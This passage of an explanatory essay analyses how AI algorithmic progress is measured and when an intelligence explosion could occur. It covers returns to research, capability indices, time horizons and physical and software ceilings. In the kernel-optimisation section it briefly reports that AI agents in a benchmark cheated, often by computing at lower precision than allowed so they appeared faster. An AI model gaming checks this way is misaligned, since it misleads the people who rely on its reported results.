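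Both calculations use the same researchers and discoveries. They differ only in the size of the training run used to value the discoveries, and this difference more than doubles r. Both values of r are below the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues obtained from the older estimate of 3× a year. All three values share the weakness that the figures for effort come from more recent years than those for efficiency.

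The small-scale value also depends on the dates used. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 instead of 2012 to 2023, which makes it about 1.9× a year and raises r to 0.57. Either period is defensible, because the baseline is a generic LSTM that was available in 2012 and still in common use when the transformer appeared. But most of the gain comes from the transformer alone, so an average rate over either period is a poor measure of how steadily ideas arrive.

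The frontier figure has a more serious problem because some of the growth credited to research comes from larger training runs. For the company in the example, which trains the same kind of transformer every year, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year. If the company's research staff and experiments also tripled every year, the usual formula would give an r of 0.44, even though the staff had found nothing.

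The small-scale figure avoids this by holding the size of the run constant. But 0.37 may still be the wrong value for a world in which compute stops growing. Compute would stop at the size of today's largest runs, so the right value depends on how much future methods would save at that size. Savings from past methods at 10^18 calculations are only indirect evidence about that.

### When compute stops growing

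Forecasts usually assume that algorithms and compute contribute to capability in the same way. If C is capability, measured so that doubling compute doubles it, then

C = A × T

On this assumption, automated researchers could keep raising C by improving A, even with a fixed stock of computers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed an extreme alternative to show what scale dependence could do to such forecasts:

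C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling A again to 200 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles its compute, T, to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000.

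An analyst who calculates efficiency in the usual way, as C divided by T, would find that it doubled from 100 to 200 in the year the company bought more computers. The discoveries had come earlier, while measured efficiency stayed the same. Once A is larger than T, measured efficiency follows compute, and dividing its growth by the growth in research effort no longer shows how hard ideas are to find.

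If the company never bought more computers, capability would stay at 10,000 no matter how many AI researchers it ran. An r above 1, estimated while compute was growing, would then wrongly predict acceleration.

The evidence supports a much milder version of this. Gundlach and colleagues assume frontier compute grows 4.2× a year, which raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 63% a year. In the min(A, T) × T model, measured efficiency would rise by the full 4.2× a year when A is above T. Steeper scaling curves also don't impose a ceiling on gains at a fixed budget. In the earlier worked example, a company whose budget stays fixed still gains from switching to the new method, and would gain again from a better one. It only misses the further savings that growth would have brought.

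### Did growing compute decide what researchers looked for?

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress might exaggerate the dependence on compute. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep getting larger. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems in their place, might look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount.

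The late discovery of the Chinchilla correction fits this account. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake survived for years partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge. This is consistent with the formula, which gives savings close to zero around 10^19 calculations. NanoGPT also provides some support, because once people had a reason to optimise one small training run, they made it 31 times as fast in under two years. But they borrowed many of the ideas, and Gundlach notes that some of the tricks may work only at that size.

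Epoch AI is more doubtful, and asks why nobody has already found methods that greatly improve performance at a fixed amount of compute if they are easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues answer that nobody had much incentive. This is only partly convincing, because academic groups have always had small budgets, could gain a great deal from such methods, and have had years to look for them.

Researchers with fixed compute might still find methods suited to their largest runs if small experiments could predict what works at that scale. A reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the transformer and mixture of experts both began in experiments of about 10^19 calculations, roughly ten million times smaller than today's largest training runs. Experiments of that size use so little compute that researchers can run enormous numbers of them. However, according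 to a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If such failures are common, automated researchers would need large test runs to choose between ideas, and a fixed stock of computers would limit how many ideas they could test.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, so forecasts based on it could be too high or too low. Progress in runs of a fixed size has been slower than the headline rates, which is a reason to expect less from automated research. But larger computers may also make it possible to test new methods, and past discoveries at smaller scales don't show how many such methods exist.

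## What changes if AI progress is scored in capability instead of compute saved?

Researchers can measure a compute saving only for results that an older method could also reach. In a review of ways to score AI agents, METR notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score would be enough to measure progress if each new generation of models made every result cheaper by the same factor. But new models also reach scores that were nearly impossible for earlier ones at any cost. Researchers can include those gains by scoring what a model can do.

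### How much compute does one step on each scale take?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind it, assumes that

score on a benchmark = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The paper finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models.

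The fit does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not imply that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Equal gains on Epoch AI's index require roughly equal percentage increases in compute. The fit uses no data on compute, so this is a finding rather than an assumption. Among models trained with the same methods at different sizes, each doubling of compute adds about 2.8 points. The evidence is thin, with only three families of four models each, and the gain per doubling ranges from about 2 to 3.3 points.

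METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) find that the horizon is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454. Equal percentage gains in the horizon therefore take equal percentage increases in compute, and each doubling takes about 4.6 times as much. Adding a fixed number of hours takes a smaller percentage increase as the horizon grows. The relationship fits two model families well, although it levels off somewhat for the largest models.

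Time horizons are hard to measure at the frontier. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of almost four doublings. The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a larger set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. According to METR (2026), correcting a modelling mistake then lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

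Elo ratings rank models by their wins and losses against each other. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, whatever the two ratings are. Adding a given number of points to a lead therefore always multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the formula doesn't include compute. On sites where people vote for the better of two answers, the odds also depend on what voters notice. Two models could differ greatly at research and still split the votes evenly on everyday questions.

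If the avoidable part of training loss falls as compute to the power −0.09, as in the earlier example of a scaling curve, cutting that part by a tenth always takes about 3.2 times as much compute. But equal absolute cuts take increasingly large multiples of compute. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 3.2 times as much, from 0.5 to 0.4 takes 12 times, and from 0.2 to 0.1 about 2,200 times. Someone who counts each cut of 0.1 as one idea would conclude that research had almost stopped, even if the compute needed to reach any given loss were still halving every year.

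### The full feedback condition

The cut-off of r = 1 applies when doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models add to research effort. With staff and computers fixed, it follows from the Jones equation in four steps:

1. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by v%. Then C is proportional to A^v.
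2. Suppose a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by u%. Then I is proportional to C^u, and therefore to A^(uv).
3. Putting this into the Jones equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λuv − β).
4. Growth speeds up as A rises if λuv is larger than β. Dividing both sides by β gives

r × u × v > 1

The three factors are the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to capability (u), and the response of capability to efficiency (v). The cut-off is r = 1 only when u × v = 1.

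Raising the capability score to a power doesn't change the conclusion. If we use the square of C instead of C, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the score by twice as large a percentage, so v doubles. A 1% rise in the new score corresponds to only about a 0.5% rise in C, so u halves, and the product of u and v stays the same. If we square efficiency instead, r doubles, v halves and u does not change.

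This matters for the Epoch Capabilities Index because its scale is arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues define capability, C, as the exponential of the index, so each point multiplies C by about 2.72. Moving the index's zero point multiplies every C by the same constant, and stretching its scale raises every C to the same power, but neither change affects the condition. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, v would be twice as large and each point would add half as much research effort.

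### Is a point on the index worth 15% more research effort?

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1 and v to be 6.5. The 6.5 is the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training compute, so they assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more compute does. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.

With these values, progress would sustain its own acceleration if u were above 1/6.5, or about 0.154, that is, if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15%.

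A rough comparison uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain.

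The true average is probably lower than 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point. Staff are also just one input to research. If they make up a third of it, making them four times as productive raises total effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a more recent METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If λ is 1, a doubling over the same gap is at most about 4% per point.

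However, the 9% figure is an average, and the response may have risen over the period. If the fourfold gain were real and the response had climbed steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17% per point by the end, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, so the average is better evidence about the past two years than about the newest models.

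The 15% threshold is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a slope fitted across all models is too steep, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. Within model families that share the same methods, the slope is about 4.0 on Epoch AI's scale. Using 4.0 with an r of 1 would raise the threshold to 25%, but those two values are inconsistent. With a flatter slope, compute explains less of the improvement in models, so algorithms must have improved faster and r must be higher. The table keeps growth in research effort at 3× a year and pairs each slope with the efficiency gain its source used or estimated.

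| Source of the slope | v | Efficiency gain per year | r | Effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 6.5 | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, within families | 4.0 | 6× | 1.6 | 16% |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, all models | 5.2 | 2.7× | 0.9 | 22% |

The first two rows nearly agree because the unit of efficiency cancels out of r × v, which equals the number of index points that algorithms add per year at fixed compute, divided by the growth rate of research effort. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates that algorithms add about 7 points a year at fixed compute, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 12. A gain of 2.4 points implies a threshold of 46%, while a gain of 12 implies 9%, which would equal the rough observed figure.

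### Why r means little without its unit

The table converts an r of 1 for algorithmic efficiency to other units, using the slopes from Cunningham and colleagues and from Whitfill and colleagues.

| Measure of progress | r | Rise in research effort needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 2-fold per doubling |
| Exponential of the index | 6.5 | 17% per point (15% in logarithms) |
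| Time horizon | 0.45 | 4.6-fold per doubling |

The value of r alone, whether 6.5 or 0.45, therefore doesn't tell us whether an explosion is near or progress will fade. That also depends on how much research effort a step in the same unit adds.

The rows lead to different conclusions because the measurements are inexact. Epoch AI estimates that a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 index points when it launched the index. If research effort has to rise 17% per point, it would need to rise about 2.2-fold per doubling of the horizon, not 4.6-fold. The gap comes from differing estimates of how much compute a longer horizon takes, and changing units can't remove it.

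### When a change of unit can reverse the answer

The argument so far assumed that C is a power of A. That assumption fails if someone replaces a score with its logarithm. Suppose AI does all the research, effort is proportional to efficiency, λ is 1 and r is 1.2. Efficiency then grows faster and faster. A second analyst tracks the same progress with a score equal to ln A. The table sets both growth rates to 1 when efficiency is 10.

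| Efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8 | 1.14 |

The capability score's percentage growth slows until efficiency reaches about 400, then speeds up. Before that point, an analyst who tracks compute saved reports acceleration and one who tracks the capability score reports a slowdown, though both have calculated correctly.

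For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues add a fourth term to the condition for acceleration in capability. Capability grows at v times the growth rate of efficiency. If v changes as algorithms improve, the condition becomes

r × u × v + (1/β) × (percentage change in v per 1% rise in A) > 1

The percentage change in v is called a superelasticity. It is zero if C is a power of A. For the logarithmic score, v is 1/ln A, which falls as A rises, so the extra term is −1.2/ln A. At an efficiency of 100, this term lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.94, so the score slows down. Efficiency and research effort are still accelerating, as the first three factors correctly predict.

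Scores with a maximum have the same problem. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% in successive years. Its success rate rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9, which looks like a sharp slowdown. METR's review describes an alternative that counts the "nines" of reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. On that scale the model gains one nine each year. Which scale is better depends on how serious a mistake is.

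Time horizons have the opposite problem, because they can become infinite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that a model with an infinite horizon could complete tasks of any length but would not be arbitrarily capable. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability becoming infinite in finite time. If capability is measured by time horizon, AI progress could meet that definition even if the resulting model had quite limited abilities.

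Their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero for the exponential of the index, because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The evidence for time horizons is less favourable, because Whitfill and colleagues get a better fit when the response to compute shrinks as compute grows, which would make the extra term negative. The response to compute may also be a poor guide to the response to algorithms if large training runs benefit more from new algorithms than small ones do.

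The term could also differ between kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, enough to keep the feedback going, while its broader abilities lag for lack of data. A single index can hide such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If software skill is what speeds up research, the overall index ranks these two models in the wrong order.

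### Can capability be converted into a number of researchers?

Forecasters often treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues offer one version, in which

effective number of AI researchers = K × C^γ

where K is the compute used to run them and γ (gamma) is how much quality counts relative to quantity. They put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, so one more index point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Multiplied by their v of 6.5, this makes a doubling of training efficiency worth between one and two doublings of the number of copies. Forethought reached a similar figure of about two by a different route. But the estimate of γ combines older studies of different tasks and models, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

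In this version, u is γ multiplied by the share of research spending spent on running AI researchers. If that share is 10%, an index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For an index point to add 15%, running AI researchers would need to take up more than half of all research spending, even with the higher value of γ.

Critics object that no number of average researchers may be able to do what one brilliant researcher does. A human who had read and understood the entire internet would approach problems from a new direction and might easily find many ideas that everyone else had missed. The historical record of adding more human researchers would then be a poor guide to what such a mind could discover. METR's tasks illustrate part of this objection, because METR chooses ones that people can't simply divide among themselves. Extra copies of a model working side by side may therefore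 not replace a longer horizon. More attempts may not make up for poor judgment either. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, agrees that most of the gains would come from better researchers rather than more of them. He converts better researchers into an equivalent number of researchers, starting from small differences between people. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more productive speeds up progress as much as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation adds another factor of 1.5, six of them make progress about 11 times as fast. In the model, this is equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers, although hiring that many average people would not have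 the same effect.

Davidson accepts that the conversion makes two unrealistic assumptions, that quality can be exchanged for copies and that extra copies help without limit, and hopes that they roughly cancel. They cancel if each further step in quality speeds up research by the same factor. If the critics are right about new directions, that factor could grow once AI is better than any human, but a shortage of computers for experiments could shrink it. Even the current factor is uncertain. Davidson's median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast, while a second calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave 2.2 times.

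Cunningham and colleagues avoid the conversion when they ask whether acceleration is happening now. Their condition for acceleration depends only on u, the response of research effort to a small gain in capability. A company could estimate u by randomly giving some teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing their progress. That estimate isn't enough to forecast what happens after AI surpasses the best human researchers, because u could change and comparing human teams can't show by how much.

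## What happens to percentage measures near a ceiling?

A quantity with a maximum can double only a limited number of times. If efficiency is currently A and can never exceed A_max, it can double at most log₂(A_max/A) more times, no matter how many researchers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If the kernel runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, its efficiency can double once more. If it runs at 90%, its efficiency can rise by only about 11%.

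The Jones equation puts no ceiling on A, so for any fixed β, A keeps growing as long as people do research. Near a ceiling, no fixed β can be right, because β has to rise without limit as the possible gains run out. How soon this matters depends on what sets the ceiling.

### Four different limits

**Hardware utilisation** can't exceed 100%. A chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data to and from memory each second. Dividing a kernel's calculations by the first rate and its data movement by the second gives two minimum times, and the kernel can't finish before the longer one. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) calculated this bound in *SOL-ExecBench* for 235 kernels taken from real AI models, then had AI agents speed up the standard versions. By their scoring formula, the median solution closed about 63% of the gap between the standard version's running time and the bound.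 The size of a kernel's speedup barely predicted how close it was to the bound. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the standard version and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

**Proven lower bounds** limit how few steps an algorithm can take. For example, a program that sorts n items by comparing pairs must distinguish n! possible orders using comparisons that each have only two outcomes. It therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so a better method could save at most 2.4%. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, notes that many standard algorithms already match a bound of this kind. Most such bounds describe only how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so programmers can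 often still make each step faster.

**Training loss** has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. This floor doesn't directly limit algorithmic efficiency, since the compute needed to reach any fixed loss above it can keep falling, as in the NanoGPT contest, where the target never changes. But it does limit progress measured by the loss itself, so *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) tracks excess loss, the part above the floor. If excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.09, as in the earlier example of a scaling curve, halving it takes about 11 doublings of effective compute. At one doubling every 16 months, one of the paper's scenarios, better algorithms alone would take about 15 years to halve it. The next halving would take another 11 doublings, so models would approach the floor without ever reaching it.

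**Landauer's limit** is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27°C. It limits how many calculations a chip can do per joule but doesn't affect how many an algorithm needs.

Ordinary silicon chips would stop becoming more energy-efficient well short of Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) multiplied the energy a transistor needs to switch reliably, which is at least ten times Landauer's limit, by the 30 to 3,000 switches needed per calculation. They also allowed for energy lost in wires and through leakage. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit calculations per joule, about 200 times what chips achieved in 2023. Graphics chips have recently doubled their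 energy efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would reach this maximum in about 20 years.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips at Landauer's limit itself would be about 3 million times as energy-efficient as current chips, assuming that each eight-bit calculation erases about ten bits. Efficiency might rise even further, because the limit applies only to computations that discard information. A reversible computation, whose inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs, has no known minimum energy (*Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, 2016).

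### Two bottlenecks with the same arithmetic

A ceiling can also arise when nobody improves part of the work. In the earlier example, two necessary processes each take 50 hours, and researchers repeatedly halve the time of one. The table adds the share of the removable time that each halving removes.

| Halvings of one process | Total hours | Overall efficiency | Gain from this step | Share of the removable time removed |
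|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 75 | 1.33 | 33% | half |
| 2 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 20% | half |
| 3 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 11% | half |
| 4 | 53.1 | 1.88 | 6% | half |
| no limit | 50 | 2.00 | | |

However many times researchers halve that process, they can't quite double the efficiency of the whole. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues write it as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is the efficiency of the whole and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes.

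The kernel at 50% utilisation follows the same table. Half of its running time is the minimum the chip needs, which corresponds to the process nobody improves, and the other half is waste. If each month of work removes half of the remaining waste, utilisation rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. Measured in percentage improvements, progress starts fast and soon slows, even though each month's work removes the same share of the remaining waste.

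### How a ceiling distorts r

The apple-picking model shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose a task uses an unavoidable amount of compute, F, plus some waste, W, and each unit of research effort removes a fraction h of the waste.

1. Efficiency is A = 1/(F + W), and its maximum, A_max, is 1/F.
2. Waste is a fraction W/(F + W) of all the compute used, which equals 1 − A/A_max.
3. Removing a fraction h of the waste therefore saves only h × (1 − A/A_max) of the total, so

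growth rate of A = h × I × (1 − A/A_max)

The share of the maximum already reached is u = A/A_max. A 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by u/(1 − u) percent, and fitting the Jones equation at that point would give this number as β. The table assumes that a month of research always removes a tenth of the waste and that λ is 1.

| Share of maximum efficiency reached | Compute saved by a month of research | Apparent β | Apparent r |
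|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 50% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 0.11 |

Researchers remove waste at the same rate in the early and late periods, but an analyst whose data stop at 10% of the maximum would conclude that returns to research are enormous and forecast far too much progress. An analyst whose data start at 80% would conclude that researchers had become unproductive or that ideas had nearly run out.

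The recent estimates of r for language models are close to 1, which is what this model gives at half the maximum efficiency. But the Jones equation also gives an r of 1 when β is 1 and there is no ceiling. A single average growth rate fits both, so the estimates don't show that language models are one doubling from a ceiling. After efficiency rose by another 60%, the apparent β would still be 1 if there were no ceiling, but it would be 4 if there were one, because efficiency would then be at 80% of the maximum.

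### Counting the share of the gap closed

When researchers know the ceiling, they can count one idea each time the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed share. Measured this way, each new record in the earlier search model with a uniform pool of techniques is worth the same number of ideas on average. The steps in the table of two processes are also equal in this unit.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a unit of this kind for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which has a ceiling of 100%. The paper combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. If AI could do half of the work at first, three doublings would raise the automated share to 80%, then 92%, then 97%.

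In this model, those gains are equally valuable even though they look smaller and smaller. Research tasks depend on one another, so the human-only tasks limit total research output. With the paper's central values, each 60% cut in human-only work multiplies the maximum research a fixed human staff could support by about ten, provided there is enough computing power for the automated part. Closing an equal share of the remaining gap therefore raises that maximum by an equal percentage.

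The automated share is an unusually easy case because its ceiling is known to be 100%. Most ceilings have to be estimated, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how even a chip's maximum speed can be estimated too high or too low. The estimate can be too high if it ignores how data fit into the chip's small, fast memory, or too low if it assumes high-precision numbers, because chips calculate faster with less precise ones.

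Errors in the ceiling matter most when the gap is small. Suppose a kernel improves from 12 microseconds to 11. This closes half of the gap if the minimum is 10, but only a quarter if a less precise number format would allow 8. When a kernel beats its bound, Lin and colleagues check both the bound and the kernel. They have good reason to, since they rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating. The most common method was to calculate at lower precision than the task allowed, which makes shorter times possible, and then convert the answer back.

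The share of the gap closed also depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Suppose the minimum is 10 hours of compute and researchers cut the actual amount from 100 hours to 50. They have closed about 56% of the gap measured in hours, but about 30% of the gap measured on a logarithmic scale.

| How the gap is measured | Before | After | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours above the minimum | 90 | 40 | 56% |
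| Percentage points below maximum efficiency | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| Doublings of efficiency left | 3.3 | 2.3 | 30% |

Lin and colleagues measure the gap to the ceiling in running time, while *GATE* measures it in logarithms, which is equivalent to counting the doublings left. Two analysts who agree on the ceiling can therefore disagree about how much of the work is done.

Lin and colleagues overstate one advantage of their unit. They report that kernels with the same threefold speedup had closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of their gaps. The lower figure is impossible for a single run under their own formula. A threefold speedup removes two-thirds of a kernel's running time, and the gap was no larger than the original running time, so the speedup must have closed at least two-thirds of the gap. The low values may come from averaging over inputs of different sizes.

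### How forecasters estimate the ceiling on AI software

None of the four limits gives a ceiling for AI software as a whole, so forecasters must estimate one indirectly. Forethought does this by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations while becoming an expert, and Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10²⁸. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, AI training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning.

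Forethought then lists reasons why human learning is itself far from the limit:

- People see very little data for the size of their brains (a factor of 10 to 100,000).
- Little of what they see is relevant to their work (3 to 10).
- Their learning materials could be much better (3 to 300).
- Brains must satisfy physical constraints that software does not (3 to 100).
- Combining the best traits of different people could produce a better learner (3 to 10).
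- Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms (3 to 30).
- People can share what they know only through slow and imperfect language (3 to 10).

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 factors of ten. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which leaves a total of 6 to 16. The size of that correction is a guess. The total describes how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't mean that today's results could be achieved with 10¹⁶ times less compute.

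*GATE* puts the ceiling much lower, at between 50 times and 100 million times the efficiency of early 2025. Its default is 10,000 times in the table of parameters and 100,000 times in the explanation below it. *GATE* gives three arguments for these numbers. The first compares the compute used to train a leading image classifier with a theoretical minimum, which gives a ratio of 10 billion. The second is a comparison with the human brain, which gives 1 trillion. The third is that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 10,000 since 2014 and will probably improve by the same factor again. The first two results are above the top of *GATE*'s range, so the arguments constrain the ceiling only loosely.

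The table converts these estimates into doublings. Their starting points differ by a few years.

| Limit | Possible improvement | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel at 50% utilisation | 2-fold | 1 |
| Energy efficiency of ordinary silicon chips | 200-fold | 7.6 |
| Landauer's limit, without reversible computing | 3 million-fold | 22 |
| AI software, *GATE*'s range | 50-fold to 10⁸-fold | 6 to 27 |
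| AI software, Forethought's range | 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold | 20 to 53 |

### How returns fall on the way to the ceiling

A forecast also needs a rule for how quickly returns worsen as the ceiling approaches. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. It used this rule for the last of the five adjustments that took its estimate from 1.4 to 1.2. With r at 1.7 and the ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, r falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Forethought expected about three orders of magnitude by 2030, so it subtracted 0.5.

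*GATE* keeps the exponents fixed and multiplies the growth rate by the share of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling that remains. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, growth after a 100-fold gain is half what it would be without the ceiling, and after a 1,000-fold gain it is a quarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets no ceiling on efficiency, so when its conditions for an explosion hold, they hold forever.

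The choice of rule can matter more than the distance to the ceiling. With Forethought's median values (an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 factors of ten away), and with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates at first and later slows. The table shows how much efficiency increases before the slowdown begins, in factors of ten. It includes a λ of 0.3 because Forethought's model uses that value for the response to extra research labour when compute for experiments is fixed.

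| How returns worsen | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| r falls evenly to zero | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Growth shrinks with the logarithmic distance left | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Research removes waste above an unavoidable minimum | 10.2 | 9.7 |

With an even decline, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so acceleration ends while nearly all of the possible improvement is still to come. If the ceiling works like unavoidable compute, hardly anyone would notice it until the last factor of ten or so. *GATE*'s rule gives such different results for the two values of λ because acceleration is very weak when λ is 0.3, so even a slight slowdown cancels it.

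No data on AI favour one of these rules over the others. Forethought says that its assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit if further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might stay the same until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### Are the limits too far away to matter soon?

If the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, AI software would take 23 years to reach it. Even if efficiency grew tenfold every year, it would take 11 years. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 is less than three factors of ten, so past growth could have continued for a long time without the ceiling having a noticeable effect. Davidson and Forethought's other researchers therefore expect a software explosion to last for several factors of ten. Forethought notes that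 Erdil and Barnett doubt it would last for more than one factor of ten.

Even if the ceiling on efficiency is far away, the growth rate could reach a limit sooner. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth would stop accelerating once the cycle of AI improving AI can't get any shorter. If each cycle doubles efficiency and takes at least a week, efficiency can double at most once a week. At that rate, it would still grow by 11 factors of ten in about 37 weeks.

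The case for an earlier slowdown rests on parts of AI development with much lower ceilings than the whole. Cooling and power supply in data centres may be one such part. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that the large gains that once offset growing demand are no longer realistic there, though it still predicts large gains from software. Within software, kernels are an obvious candidate for a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when a program has to run faster. If those parts also have low ceilings, AI would produce what they call a "growth spurt", rapid progress that stalls once the easy part is finished.

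One part of software efficiency that nears its ceiling can distort r for the whole field, even if that ceiling is far below any estimate of the ceiling for AI software as a whole. Suppose r is 1.2 and a quarter of the growth in efficiency came from better use of chips. Once utilisation is close to 100%, the same growth in research effort yields only three-quarters as much growth in efficiency, and r falls to 0.9. Progress then slows instead of accelerating, even though most of the distance to the final ceiling remains. The fall in r would be smaller if the people and AI systems that had worked on utilisation could do equally useful work elsewhere.

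Researchers can also get past a low ceiling by replacing the component that has it. In the example of two processes, improving one of them can't bring the total below 50 hours, but a new method that makes the other unnecessary can. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was a replacement of this kind, and nobody would have predicted it by measuring how efficiently LSTMs used their chips. The ceilings of today's components are therefore good evidence about how long people can keep improving those components, but much weaker evidence about AI software as a whole.

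## Can data show which unit is right?

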